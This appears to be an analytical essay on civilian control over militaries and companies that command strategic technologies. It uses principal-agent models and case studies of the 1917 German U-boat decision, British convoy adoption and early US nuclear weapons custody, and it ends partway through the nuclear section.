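# Civilian control over military and industrial actors that command strategic technologies

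## What civilian control means and why legal authority can fall short

Civilian control of the military is the rule that officials who answer to the public through law decide how a country uses its weapons, and that the people who hold the weapons carry out those decisions. In a democracy, the rule rests on two steps of delegation. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes these steps in the American case, where the public gives a government the power to govern and the government gives a military the task of using force. Civilian control also concerns companies that build, own or run something a country's defense depends on, such as a satellite network or an AI model.

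The rule is hardest to uphold with strategic technologies, meaning capabilities that can decide a war or a country's security, such as the submarine in 1917, the atomic bomb after 1945 and the most capable AI models of 2026. At first, only a few people understand such a technology and only one or two organizations have it, so civilian leaders may have the right to give orders about something they can neither operate nor judge. The general problem is older than these technologies. Peter Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, described it as the need for a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorize.

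### Defiance and abuse

Civilian control can fail in two ways. The military or company that holds a strategic technology can defy civilian leaders, or those leaders can use the technology to escape the legal limits on their own power.

Defiance rarely takes the form of a coup. The United States has never had one, but Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, argue that counting coups misses most of what matters. Officers can campaign in public against a policy, make policy decisions without civilian input, or limit the options left to civilians. Their examples include Colin Powell, who in 1992 was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the American military. While Congress, the administration and the presidential candidates were still debating intervention in Bosnia, Powell argued against it in an on-the-record newspaper interview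 and in an article of his own. Sulmasy and Yoo also quote the historian Richard Kohn, who saw "no conspiracy but repeated efforts" by the armed forces to frustrate or evade civilian authority in the decade after the Cold War. Other observers defend the same conduct, saying that experts are keeping amateurs from serious mistakes.

Defining civilian control as military obedience makes abuse by civilian leaders harder to recognize, because an obedient military makes that abuse possible. Sulmasy and Yoo discuss an example. In November 2001 President George W. Bush ordered special military courts for terrorism suspects. Some military lawyers objected and wanted ordinary courts-martial, but the civilians in the Pentagon went ahead. In 2006 the Supreme Court held, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, that the special courts violated the Geneva Conventions. Yoo had served in the Bush administration, so he was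 not a neutral observer. He and Sulmasy treat the lawyers' resistance as a strain on civilian control, but the lawyers were resisting a policy that the Court then found unlawful.

The words "through law" in the definition therefore limit what civilian officials can demand. Feaver holds that "in a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong", and *Agency Theory*, an assessment of his ideas for African democracies, cites this with approval. That right covers foolish policies but cannot sensibly cover illegal ones, because the officials' claim to obedience comes from the law.

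### Objective and subjective control

Most modern arguments about how to secure obedience start from *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. He favored what he called objective control, in which a professional, politically neutral officer corps in effect gets autonomy in exchange for obedience. *Agency Theory* quotes his later summary, which has four parts: officers are highly professional and know the limits of their competence; they submit to the political leaders who make the basic decisions on foreign and military policy; those leaders accept an area of military autonomy; and, as a result, soldiers and politicians interfere little in each other's affairs.

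Under subjective control, by contrast, civilians tie the military to their own groups and interests, such as a party or a social class, and officers obey because they share their civilian leaders' aims. Huntington thought this eroded professional skill and pulled officers into politics. It also raises the risk of abuse, because a corps that owes its position to one faction has more reason to help that faction stay in office than a corps that serves any legitimate government.

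Critics have raised several objections to objective control. If willingness to submit to civilians is part of what makes an officer professional, then professionalism cannot explain why officers submit. Kohn worried that keeping soldiers out of politics this way also reduces civilian control over military affairs. Huntington also thought that American society would have to become more conservative to sustain the military it needed in the Cold War, but it became more individualistic and the United States still prevailed. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver argues that the pattern of those decades was much closer to subjective control than to objective control.

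Eliot Cohen, a former student of Huntington's, attacked the idea of a separate military sphere in *Supreme Command* (2002). He called it the "normal theory", in which civilians give soldiers "as free a hand as possible in military matters" (quoted in The National Interest's *Fighting Men*). He contrasted it with the practice of four wartime leaders who had ignored this advice, Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. Each learned enough about the conduct of war to ask his generals uncomfortable questions. The Claremont Review of Books' *Supreme Command* stresses that none of them simply dictated, and that all tolerated and promoted men who disagreed with them. Cohen called this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the civilian has the last word, and he told an audience at Harvard that it was "not about bullying or intimidation" (The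 Harvard Crimson, 2002).

Cohen's four leaders all succeeded, so their cases cannot show that close questioning causes success. A fair test would also include politicians who meddled and lost. Many American officers drew the opposite lesson from Vietnam, blaming the defeat on civilian interference. Still, Cohen's objection is especially strong for strategic technologies. When the choice of a weapon or a target can bring another country into a war, political ends cannot be separated from military means, and a leader who stays out of the technical detail in effect lets someone else make the political decision.

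### When an agent obeys

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver, who had earlier studied control over American nuclear weapons, proposed a replacement for Huntington's theory. He treated the civilian leader as what economists call a principal, who assigns a task, and the military as the agent, who carries it out. The agent "works" when it diligently does what the principal wants, and "shirks" when it pursues something else, however energetically. Shirking therefore includes leaks, foot-dragging, and advice that inflates the estimated cost of a mission the generals dislike.

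Economists usually take it for granted that a principal who catches an agent shirking will punish it. Feaver dropped that assumption, because civilians may be unable or unwilling to punish an army. In simplified form, the agent complies when

chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × cost of punishment > gain from going its own way.

Suppose a commander would gain 30 units, in career, prestige or policy terms, by ignoring an instruction. Civilians would notice with probability 0.8 and, if they noticed, would punish the commander with probability 0.5. A punished commander would lose 100 units. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40, which exceeds the gain of 30, so the commander complies.

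A strategic technology changes the chance of punishment more than any other term, because punishing the holder also hurts the government. Dependence is how much a government would lose, and for how long, if it had to replace the holder of a capability. Suppose the government loses 5 units for each month without this commander, and a competent successor needs ten months to take over, so that dismissal means a loss of 50. Suppose also that the government's gain from punishing, through restored obedience and deterrence of others, varies with the offense and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The government will punish only when the gain is above 50, which gives the probability of 0.5 in the example. If the successor instead needs sixteen months, the loss rises to 80, the chance of punishment falls to 0.2, and the expected penalty falls to 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16, so the commander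 disobeys. He switches from obeying to disobeying when the replacement time reaches twelve and a half months, even though the law, the offense and the formal penalty stay the same.

Closer supervision would not help much here. Even if civilians detected every breach, the expected penalty at sixteen months would be only 20. A harsher penalty can help, unless it removes the one person or supplier the government cannot do without, because that also increases the government's own loss. Having a second supplier or a trained successor in place before the quarrel starts does help.

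The numbers are invented, but punishment is uncertain in real cases too. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare Douglas MacArthur's conduct under President Truman with Powell's resistance to President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. They see little doubt that both generals were insubordinate. Truman dismissed MacArthur, while Clinton kept Powell and settled for a compromise. Two cases are weak support for a theory of when presidents punish, but they show that exposing insubordination does not guarantee punishment.

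Civilians have other means of control besides dismissal. *Agency Theory* describes several from Feaver's lists, including choosing officers with care, limiting what the military may decide, holding audits and hearings, and relying on what he calls fire alarms, which are journalists, think tanks or rival services with their own reasons to report misconduct. Civilians can also cut budgets or use military courts. Shared aims and a sense of honor affect the other side of the inequality by making defiance less attractive. Feaver adds that the power to punish depends on soldiers' willingness to accept punishment, so he doubted that his theory would apply unchanged to countries where coups are a real danger.

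One limitation of the inequality is that it measures obedience without considering whether an order is lawful. Feaver's catalog of punishments runs from a private rebuke to Stalin's execution of thousands of officers, and fear of execution produces plenty of compliance. Michael Desch's *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999) offers a rival explanation of when control is strong. It attributes the strength of control to the threats a country faces and expects control to be weakest when the threat is lowest. In wartime, his account and the argument from dependence have different implications. Danger may unite soldiers and politicians behind a common aim, but it also makes losing an indispensable commander or supplier more damaging.

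### Formal and real authority

Feaver's inequality takes the chance of detecting shirking as given, but a minister who does not know whether an operation needs another six months cannot tell honest advice from shirking. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model this kind of knowledge gap and distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They write about firms, but remark that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

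In the model, a leader and an agent face several possible projects, at least one of them very bad, and at first neither can tell them apart. Both put effort into finding out, and the leader succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the leader learns what the options are, she picks her favorite, even if the agent disagrees. If she does not, she does better to approve the agent's proposal than to guess, because a guess could land on the very bad project and the agent's aims partly overlap with hers. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. The agent therefore effectively decides whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

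If an expert agent is informed 90 percent of the time (*e* = 0.9) and the leader only 20 percent (*E* = 0.2), the agent's real authority is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The leader has full legal authority but decides only 20 percent of the time. In the remaining 8 percent, neither knows enough and nothing happens. If she raises *E* to 0.6, by hiring her own scientists or by questioning her generals as Cohen's four leaders did, the agent's share falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, even though her legal powers haven't changed.

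That calculation holds the agent's effort fixed, but Aghion and Tirole expect it to drop, because an agent whose proposals the leader often overrules has less reason to develop them. If his effort shrinks in proportion to the chance that his view will count, *e* falls from 0.9 to 0.45 when *E* rises from 0.2 to 0.6. His real authority drops further, to 0.18, but the chance that nobody knows what to do rises to 22 percent. This drawback of supervision is the part of Huntington's case for military autonomy that survives Cohen's criticism.

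Two further results are relevant to strategic technologies. First, the more urgent a decision, the more likely the leader is to approve a subordinate's proposal after a cursory look. Second, what the leader knows depends partly on what the subordinate chooses to tell her. When their aims are far apart, he gains by withholding information that would let her overrule him.

Aghion and Tirole's model omits possession, the physical or technical hold on a capability. In the model, a leader with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate's choice, so nobody holds a key, code or switch that she lacks. Aghion and Tirole also assume a competitive supply of possible agents at the outset, and their basic version has no option to quit. These assumptions are reasonable for an office but doubtful when only one organization can run a new weapon. The model has no legal limits on the leader, so a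 well-informed leader who breaks the law counts as a success.

### Where companies differ from officers

Governments have long relied on contractors in war. In 2010, three US government departments and agencies had more than 260,000 contractor employees in Afghanistan and Iraq, outnumbering the US military and civilian personnel there, according to Fahn and Hadjer (2014). Headcount is a poor guide to dependence, though, because an army can replace a caterer in weeks but may have no substitute for a supplier with a few hundred engineers.

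An officer swears an oath, stands in a chain of command and can go to prison for refusing a lawful order. A company is outside that chain and may turn down business for almost any reason unless a statute requires otherwise. One such statute in the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the president require firms to give priority to defense orders. A firm that declines a contract has not defied anyone, and one that signs is bound only to do what it promised. Companies can therefore refuse lawful requests, whereas an officer may refuse only unlawful orders. That freedom is an obstacle to a government with a legitimate need as well as to one bent on abuse.

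The firm also has owners to satisfy and other customers to serve. If most of its revenue comes from elsewhere, losing a government contract hurts it less. In the first example above, reducing the punishment from 100 to 60 lowers the expected penalty from 40 to 24, and the agent stops complying even though the government is as willing to punish as before.

Ownership changes the second model more deeply. Aghion and Tirole, following earlier economists, treat ownership of an asset as a source of formal authority because the owner has the right to decide how to use it. The state owns its warships, but it has only those rights over a contractor's satellites or software that a contract or statute provides. When the agent holds formal authority in the model, he decides whenever he is informed, which happens with probability *e*. If *e* is 0.9, he decides with probability 0.9 whether the government's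 own knowledge is 0.2 or 0.6. That increase in government expertise halved the agent's share of decisions when the leader could overrule him, but here it has no effect. A government in this position has to acquire the right to decide as well as the knowledge to use it.

Emergency powers to compel or take over a firm are an intermediate case. They resemble what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can take the decision back but loses a lot by doing so. A government would therefore intervene only when more is at stake than it would lose by intervening, and a firm that knows the size of that loss can judge how far it can go without provoking intervention.

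### Five questions

Taken together, these arguments suggest five things to ask whenever soldiers, officials or a company command a strategic technology.

- Who has possession? An order to stop means little if only the recipient can operate the switch.
- Who has the knowledge? Civilians need enough of it to judge a proposal, and they need some source of it other than the organization making the proposal.
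- Who can be replaced, how soon and at what loss? This applies to a particular general or chief executive as well as to the whole organization, and the two answers can differ widely.
- What does the law allow? The question covers what civilians may order, what the holder may refuse, and who can stop the civilians themselves.
- How much time is there? A decision due within hours favors whoever already has the knowledge and the equipment, while a dispute that lasts for years gives a government the chance to train successors, find other suppliers or change the law.

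## Submarine warfare in 1917: the German High Command and the British Admiralty

In early 1917, the German and British governments each had to make decisions about submarine warfare on the advice of admirals who understood the subject far better than any minister. Germany had to decide whether its submarines, the U-boats, should sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning, and Britain had to decide how to protect those ships. The German chancellor distrusted his navy's forecast but deferred to it. The British navy reversed its own advice in late April, after three disastrous months.

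Under the laws of war then in force, a warship had to stop a merchant ship, search it and see the crew to safety before sinking it. A U-boat that surfaced to do this exposed itself to ramming and gunfire, sometimes from British warships disguised as freighters. Under unrestricted submarine warfare, U-boats would drop this procedure and attack any ship near Britain, including neutral ones. Because Americans sailed in those waters, the policy would probably bring war with the United States. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) collects the main German accounts of the decision: the report of a parliamentary inquiry of 1920 and the memoirs of five participants, all of whom wrote after the defeat and had reputations to protect.

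### Who could decide in Berlin

Imperial Germany had only part of what civilian control requires. The chancellor ran the civil government, but he owed his post to Kaiser Wilhelm II, and the elected parliament, the Reichstag, could not vote him out. The Kaiser was also commander-in-chief, and the heads of the army's High Command and the navy's Admiralty Staff reported directly to him. The chancellor could therefore argue with them but not give them orders.

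The chancellor had a strong legal claim to a say in U-boat policy. In October 1916 Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor since 1909, told the High Command that the Kaiser had the final word, but that the chancellor alone was constitutionally responsible for advising him on the question because it affected relations with neutral states. General Erich Ludendorff, who wanted the submarine campaign, conceded in his memoirs that Bethmann Hollweg was right about this.

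Bethmann had already used his authority successfully in March 1916, when the Admiralty Staff and the army's chief, Erich von Falkenhayn, both asked for unrestricted warfare and the Kaiser sided with the chancellor. Bethmann had gone through the navy's plan himself. The navy would assign 17 boats to four stations around Britain and expected them to sink about 200,000 tons of shipping a month there. He compared this with the 650,000 tons of new ships he thought the enemy had built in 1915 and the 1.5 million tons of stranded German shipping that the enemy might seize in neutral ports. He also knew that in 1915 the navy had wrongly predicted that Britain would yield within six weeks. When he took control of the press on naval matters away from Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the campaign's best-known advocate, Tirpitz resigned and the government stayed in office.

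Five months later the Kaiser replaced Falkenhayn with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who brought Ludendorff as his deputy. The two had driven the Russians out of East Prussia in 1914 and were the most popular men in Germany. The Kaiser disliked Ludendorff and resisted the appointment, but according to the vice-chancellor, Karl Helfferich, he came to believe the pair were irreplaceable. Bethmann had urged the change, telling the Kaiser that he could not get through a long war without the nation's heroes leading the army.

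At first the new commanders opposed an immediate U-boat campaign, because Romania had just entered the war and they had no troops to spare if other neutrals followed. Bethmann then used their prestige to prevent a Reichstag majority for the campaign, telling the deputies that his view matched the commanders'. But this also made the decision depend on Hindenburg's opinion. On October 7, 1916, the Centre Party, whose votes were decisive, declared that the chancellor should base his decision essentially on the High Command's, and that he could count on the Reichstag's consent if the High Command favored the campaign. Once Hindenburg changed his mind, Bethmann would have the support of neither the army nor parliament.

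### The Holtzendorff memorandum

The navy's case reached its final form in a memorandum that Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, head of the Admiralty Staff, sent to Hindenburg on December 22, 1916. Holtzendorff (1916) argued that Germany had to win before August 1917, because after that all the belligerents would be exhausted and Germany would lose its future as a world power. He reasoned that Britain kept the other Allies in the war and depended on imports, so Germany should attack the ships that carried them.

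He first estimated how much shipping that was. He started with 20 million tons of British merchant ships and subtracted those serving the military, the coastal trade and the Allies, and those under repair, which left about 8 million. British port statistics suggested a lower figure, about 6.75 million. Adding other Allied and neutral ships, he put the whole supply fleet at 10.75 million tons.

The U-boats would sink 600,000 tons a month. In addition, two-fifths of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping, or 1.2 million tons, would stay away out of fear. After five months the loss would be

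(5 × 600,000 + 1,200,000) ÷ 10,750,000 ≈ 39 percent.

Under the existing rules, U-boats could sink perhaps 400,000 tons a month and would frighten no one away, for a loss of about 18 percent. Unrestricted warfare would remove 2.2 million tons more, and more than half of that depended on frightening neutral shipowners into staying away. Holtzendorff therefore insisted on giving neutrals no time to prepare.

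He then argued that Britain, short of ships, would "be forced to sue for peace within five months". A poor world harvest would force it to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, tying up another 750,000 tons of shipping. Rationing would not save Britain, he argued, because its government lacked the authority and its people lacked the discipline. He offered no calculation showing why a loss of 39 percent would break Britain when a loss of 18 percent would not.

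Finally, he discounted the United States. He thought war with it was serious and worth every effort to avoid, but he argued that American troops could not cross in large numbers without ships and that American money could not replace ships. He said the campaign had to begin by February 1.

Outside experts had helped to write all this. The historian Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, lists bankers, grain merchants, industrialists and a Heidelberg economics professor, and calls them a "seemingly irrefutable cross-section" of German business. But the inquiry of 1920 found that the navy had consulted no specialists in the shipping trade and that most of the people it did consult were known supporters of the campaign. The two descriptions are compatible, because the navy consulted real experts but chose them itself.

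### From the memorandum to Pless

Germany had people who could have tested the memorandum. Helfferich, an economist by training, had told a Reichstag committee in October that even if Britain's trading fleet shrank from 12 million tons to 8 million, it would still be larger than Germany's prewar merchant fleet. That fleet, of about 5 million tons, had carried much more than Germany's own supplies. Officials with long experience of America had also sent home detailed warnings. Franz von Papen, the former military attaché in Washington, had told Falkenhayn that Germany would lose the war if the United States joined its enemies. But the inquiry found that these reports stayed within a small official circle, and that the High Command's head of intelligence had stopped Papen from briefing the press on American resources. The Reichstag therefore debated the campaign with little information besides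 the navy's figures.

The government was also seeking a negotiated peace. It had encouraged President Woodrow Wilson to mediate and had made its own peace offer on December 12. After the Allies rejected the offer, army headquarters took a harder line in its telegrams, announcing that Hindenburg could no longer bear responsibility for the course of the war if the government refused. Bethmann understood this as a threat to force a choice between the High Command and himself.

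On January 8, 1917, the military leaders met at Pless, the army's headquarters in Silesia. According to the inquiry's report in Gay's collection, they resolved unanimously on unrestricted warfare and agreed to seek a new chancellor if Bethmann would not cooperate. Bethmann arrived the next morning, and the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet told him that the Kaiser was already convinced. Helfferich had spent the night working through the navy's memorandum and telegraphed a rebuttal. He argued that if America entered the war, it would treat Britain's bread supply as its own concern. By eating a tenth less grain, Americans could free 1.7 million tons, or three months of British supply, so the campaign might leave Britain better fed. He also pointed out that British grain stocks would keep falling over the winter, so Germany would lose nothing by waiting a few weeks.

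The meeting with the Kaiser that evening lasted about half an hour. Holtzendorff promised success and Hindenburg asked for the campaign. Bethmann answered that neither its success nor its failure could be proved. He said that he rated American help to the Allies more highly than the generals did, but that he could not advise the Kaiser to contradict his military advisers. The Kaiser ordered the campaign to begin on February 1. The next day the High Command still asked him to dismiss Bethmann, and he declined for the moment.

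Bethmann considered resigning but stayed because, he later explained, his departure would have changed nothing, and would have alarmed Germany's allies and divided the country. The inquiry thought he gave up too soon. It asked whether a majority might have backed a negotiated peace if he and Helfferich had told the Reichstag what they knew and refused to carry on. Bethmann dismissed the idea of leading the left against Hindenburg and the Reichstag majority as a catastrophic adventure. By February he was defending the decision in public. In a speech to the Reichstag, reported in the newspaper article *Bethmann-Hollweg on Submarine Warfare*, he cited the larger number of U-boats and the bad harvest as grounds for confidence.

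Bethmann had one more chance on January 28, when a telegram from Washington reported that Wilson was ready to try again for peace talks. Officials told him that the U-boats had already sailed and that the navy could not recall most of them. The inquiry later doubted this, although it also thought that nobody in Germany had the power to stop the campaign by then. Bethmann could not check for himself, because only the navy could communicate with the boats.

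### Where the forecast failed

The U-boats sank close to as much shipping as the navy's memorandum had projected. According to Herwig, they sank an average of 629,862 tons a month in the first four months and 506,069 in the next two. Allied losses peaked in April, at more than 850,000 tons by most counts. Germany achieved this with 111 boats in service, about 32 of them on patrol around Britain and in the Atlantic at any one time.

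The errors concerned food, merchant shipping and trade rather than naval matters. Britain rationed lightly, mixed other grains into its bread, plowed up grassland and gave grain priority over other cargoes. Four ships could carry the 15,000 tons of grain it needed each day. The experts had taken the bad American wheat harvest of 1916 as normal and had overlooked large stocks left over from 1915. Holtzendorff had also treated the ships then serving Britain as irreplaceable, although the world's total tonnage was about twice what Britain had. Germany soon had to make agreements with nearby neutrals that let them continue trading with Britain, which weakened the fear on which much of the calculation depended.

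The United States declared war on April 6. As the German navy had predicted, the American army was slow to arrive, with only 225,000 men in France by the end of the year. By the summer of 1918, however, 10,000 were landing every day. Almost half of the soldiers whom the US Navy escorted to France crossed in German liners that the American government had seized. Holtzendorff had expected sabotage to put these ships out of action. Ludendorff had never taken the promise of five months literally, but he had wrongly counted on a decisive effect within twelve, before the Americans could matter.

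The conservative deputy Schultz-Bromberg, a member of the 1920 inquiry, signed its report only under protest and added a minority report. He complained that his colleagues had never finished questioning Hindenburg and Ludendorff and had ignored evidence of how near Britain came to losing. He had a point about the danger to Britain. When the American admiral William Sims reached London in April 1917, Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told him that the Germans would win unless the shipping losses stopped, and that he could see no solution. But Jellicoe was assuming that convoys would not work. Holtzendorff had made the same assumption in his forecast, which came closest to being right while the British Admiralty still shared that assumption.

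### How a threat to resign works

By July 1917 Britain had shown no sign of suing for peace. Matthias Erzberger, whose Centre Party had handed the decision to the generals nine months earlier, attacked the navy's figures before the Reichstag's main committee and called for a negotiated peace. Bethmann lost his remaining support among both the deputies who wanted peace and those who thought him too weak to win. Hindenburg and Ludendorff then told the Kaiser that they would resign if Bethmann stayed. Bethmann resigned on July 13. The High Command approved of his successor, Georg Michaelis, a Prussian food administrator with little political standing.

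The commanders broke no law. The Kaiser kept his full legal power to refuse their resignations, accept them, or keep his chancellor, but a threat to resign makes using that power more damaging. In the compliance model, a government hesitates to dismiss an officer it cannot replace. A commander who offers to resign confronts the government with the same loss, but he chooses the timing and does not have to disobey first. The Kaiser's two sets of advisers could no longer work together, and he could find another chancellor in a single day but had no comparable replacement for Hindenburg.

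The events of 1916 to 1918 allow a rough check on this explanation, because the constitution hardly changed while the outcomes did. Falkenhayn and Tirpitz lost in March 1916, but Hindenburg and Ludendorff won in January and July 1917. In October 1918, with the war lost and his reputation gone, Ludendorff offered to resign again, and the Kaiser let him go. Germany also had far more U-boats in 1917 than in early 1916, and a real peace initiative had just failed, so the generals' argument had improved along with their standing. Bethmann cited both as reasons for giving in, but he called the commanders' prestige decisive.

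The commanders strengthened their threat by declaring that they could not take responsibility for the war without the U-boats, because any later defeat would then look like the chancellor's fault. They also offered to bear the military consequences of American entry, but risked little by doing so, since nobody could hold them to account. The memoirs in Gay's collection support this, as Hindenburg ends his passage on the campaign by blaming the defeat on non-military causes.

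### The Admiralty's count

The British government also depended on its navy. For centuries navies had protected merchant ships by grouping them in convoys escorted by warships, but in early 1917 the Admiralty rejected this method for ordinary ocean trade. It argued that a group of ships made a larger target and that merchant captains could not keep formation at night or while zigzagging. Several captains whom Jellicoe consulted in February agreed that they could not keep formation. The Admiralty also argued that fast ships would have to wait for slow ones and that ports would jam when a whole convoy docked at once. According to Herwig, Holtzendorff had dismissed convoys for much the same reasons, including the inexperience of merchant captains.

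The objection to convoys that seemed final was that the Admiralty had too few destroyers to escort the traffic. This objection rested on a weekly statement that showed about 2,500 ships entering British ports and a similar number leaving. Those figures included coasters, ferries and other small craft, some of which called at several ports in a week. The government published them to reassure neutrals, since a few dozen sinkings look trivial beside 5,000 movements. Naval planners then used the same total to judge whether convoys were possible.

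Commander Reginald Henderson, an officer in the Admiralty's anti-submarine division, was organizing escorts for the ships that carried British coal to France. The French had pressed for these "controlled sailings", which began in February and lost very few ships. To plan them, Henderson needed accurate information on ship movements, so he turned to the Ministry of Shipping, a new civilian department that allocated merchant ships to cargoes. Its officials, among them Norman Leslie, had records of individual voyages and counted between 120 and 140 arrivals of ocean-going ships a week.

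Convoys were feasible because 140 arrivals a week needed only seven inbound convoys of 20 ships, whereas 2,500 would have needed 125. America's entry into the war then brought more destroyers. On April 26 Rear Admiral Alexander Duff, the head of the anti-submarine division, recommended a general system of convoys, and Jellicoe approved it on April 27. That same day, Jellicoe was still writing to the First Lord, the minister in charge of the navy, that "our present policy is heading straight for disaster". A trial convoy left Gibraltar in May.

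The other objections mostly proved wrong in practice. Merchant crews learned to keep formation, and Herwig notes that the regularity of convoys made ports and railways more efficient. In a wide ocean, 20 ships sailing together are only slightly easier to spot than one, so the fear that convoys would make a larger target was mistaken. Most U-boats now saw an empty sea, and those that did find a convoy met its escort. Herwig gives losses of 393 out of 95,000 convoyed ships, about 0.4 percent. Total sinkings fell more slowly, because it took months to extend the system and many ships still sailed alone, but by November they were down to about 300,000 tons a month.

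### Lloyd George or the Admiralty

Credit for the change has long been disputed. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, claimed it in his war memoirs. In February his cabinet secretary, Maurice Hankey, had given him a paper in favor of convoys, and junior naval officers were briefing him without their superiors' knowledge. On April 25 the War Cabinet agreed that he should visit the Admiralty to look into the anti-submarine campaign. By his account, the admirals suddenly accepted that convoys were possible because they expected him to come and give orders.

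Jellicoe and Duff denied that Lloyd George's visit to the Admiralty had prompted the decision to adopt convoys. They had approved the system by April 27, three days before he arrived. They said they had acted because of April's heavy losses, the success of the coal sailings, the corrected figures and the promise of American escorts. The Admiralty had also agreed to convoys for the Scandinavian trade earlier that month, well before the prime minister announced his visit.

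The dates fit both accounts, since Duff wrote his recommendation one day after the War Cabinet met. One day of political pressure is very unlikely to have produced a worked-out scheme from officers who had no interest in it, and the coal and Scandinavian sailings show that the navy was already moving toward convoys. But Lloyd George's coming visit very likely affected how quickly Jellicoe signed. Lloyd George's memoirs are weakest on the ten weeks between Hankey's paper and the visit, when he had the arguments for convoys but did not impose them on the navy. His coalition depended on Conservative votes, and his First Lord, Sir Edward Carson, was powerful on that side and supported the admirals, so for much of the spring Lloyd George had far less real authority over the navy than formal authority.

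Lloyd George had an advantage that Bethmann lacked, because he could replace his admirals. Jellicoe was respected but had no public following to compare with Hindenburg's, so a resignation over convoys would have embarrassed Lloyd George without bringing him down. When the government dismissed Jellicoe in December 1917, the navy carried on under his deputy.

That helps to explain why figures from outside the navy changed policy in London and had no effect at Pless. Helfferich's work was at least as good as the Ministry of Shipping's. But the shipping officials corrected an error about the present that anyone with the port records could check in a few days, and the correction removed the main argument against convoys. Helfferich was disputing a prediction about how much hunger the British would endure, and he could show only that the navy's answer was a guess. The generals had already said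 what they would do if the Kaiser preferred Helfferich's guess to theirs. The British figures also reached people who wanted an alternative. Jellicoe was losing the war at sea by his own account and could adopt convoys without giving up anything he valued, whereas Holtzendorff had staked his service's future on the U-boats.

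## American nuclear weapons, 1945–1974: custody, delegated authority and locks

After 1945 American presidents placed the atomic bomb with a civilian agency, which would release it to the armed forces only on the president's order. Neither Bethmann nor Lloyd George had thought of taking submarines or escorts away from their navies in a similar way in 1917. The American arrangement lasted in full for less than five years. Later presidents handed the weapons over to the armed forces, gave some commanders permission to use them in an emergency, and then began to put locks on them.

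### The orders of 1945

On July 25, 1945, General Thomas Handy sent a written order for atomic attacks on Japan to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the Army's strategic bombers in the Pacific. Handy was acting Army chief of staff while General George Marshall attended the Potsdam conference with President Truman. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, had drafted the order. His project had built the bomb with the help of large industrial contractors. The order, *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945), named four cities and directed Spaatz to attack one of them after about August 3, once the weather allowed visual bombing. More bombs were to follow "as soon as made ready by the project staff."

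The order cited the approval of Marshall and of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Truman had agreed to the use of the bomb, and the Department of Energy's historians treat him as the final source of the authorization. But after July 25 the pace of the attacks depended on the weather and on how fast the factories worked. The August 9 attack on Nagasaki needed no further decision in Washington. The crew had set out for Kokura but could not see the target, so they turned to Nagasaki.

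The next day Groves (1945) told Marshall that another bomb would be ready sooner than expected and could be dropped in the first suitable weather after August 17 or 18. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the president". Truman told his cabinet the same day that there would be no more atomic bombing, according to *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (The President and the Bomb). Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible.

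Truman could easily stop the attacks because the last components had not yet left New Mexico and he had a week to spare. His successors had to plan for thousands of weapons, many already loaded on aircraft, and for the chance that they would have only minutes to decide.

### A civilian owner

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians to develop, manufacture and hold atomic weapons. Congress had rejected an earlier bill that would have let serving officers sit on the governing board and run the program's daily operations. Many scientists, who had resented Army secrecy during the war, opposed that bill. The act gave the armed forces a liaison committee and assigned oversight of the program to a joint committee of Congress. It also let the president transfer weapons to the armed forces when he thought national defense required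 it.

The Atomic Energy Commission took over a very small stockpile. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), which stayed secret for years, Truman learned at a White House briefing in April 1947 that the country had about 13 bombs. None of them were assembled, and the country had no trained team ready to assemble one.

The armed forces soon asked for custody, arguing that they could not be ready to use bombs that another agency held. David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, answered that soldiers could not rely on weapons they had never stored or maintained. The two sides met in New Mexico in May 1948. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, said that the bombs needed constant inspection by people who could also see how to improve them, and that soldiers could not learn to do this. General Kenneth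 Nichols, who headed the military's atomic organization, replied that the men who would use a bomb in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing it. He also wanted one chain of command over men and weapons, because divided authority could cause a task to fail through confusion even if nobody was negligent.

In late June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and Truman sent bombers to Europe but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. On July 21 James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, asked him to transfer the whole stockpile to the military. Truman refused, and three days later he said publicly that the custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities. In his letter to Forrestal he added practical reasons, including the close link between looking after the weapons and improving them. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman also did not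 want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. Forrestal understood that Truman might reconsider after the November election.

Bradbury's technical argument did not last, because soldiers learned the work. By 1950 the commission had 11 people at one storage site, code-named Baker, while the armed forces had about 500, including the teams that inspected and assembled the bombs. At least one commissioner came to consider civilian custody "an empty concept". The commission's employees could not have held off 500 soldiers, but their custody still made an unauthorized attack harder. The nuclear core of the bombs of that period, called the capsule, was separate from the casing and explosives, and someone had to insert it before use. A commander acting alone would first have had to seize capsules from people who did not answer to him, which would probably have alerted Washington.

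### Why custody passed to the armed forces

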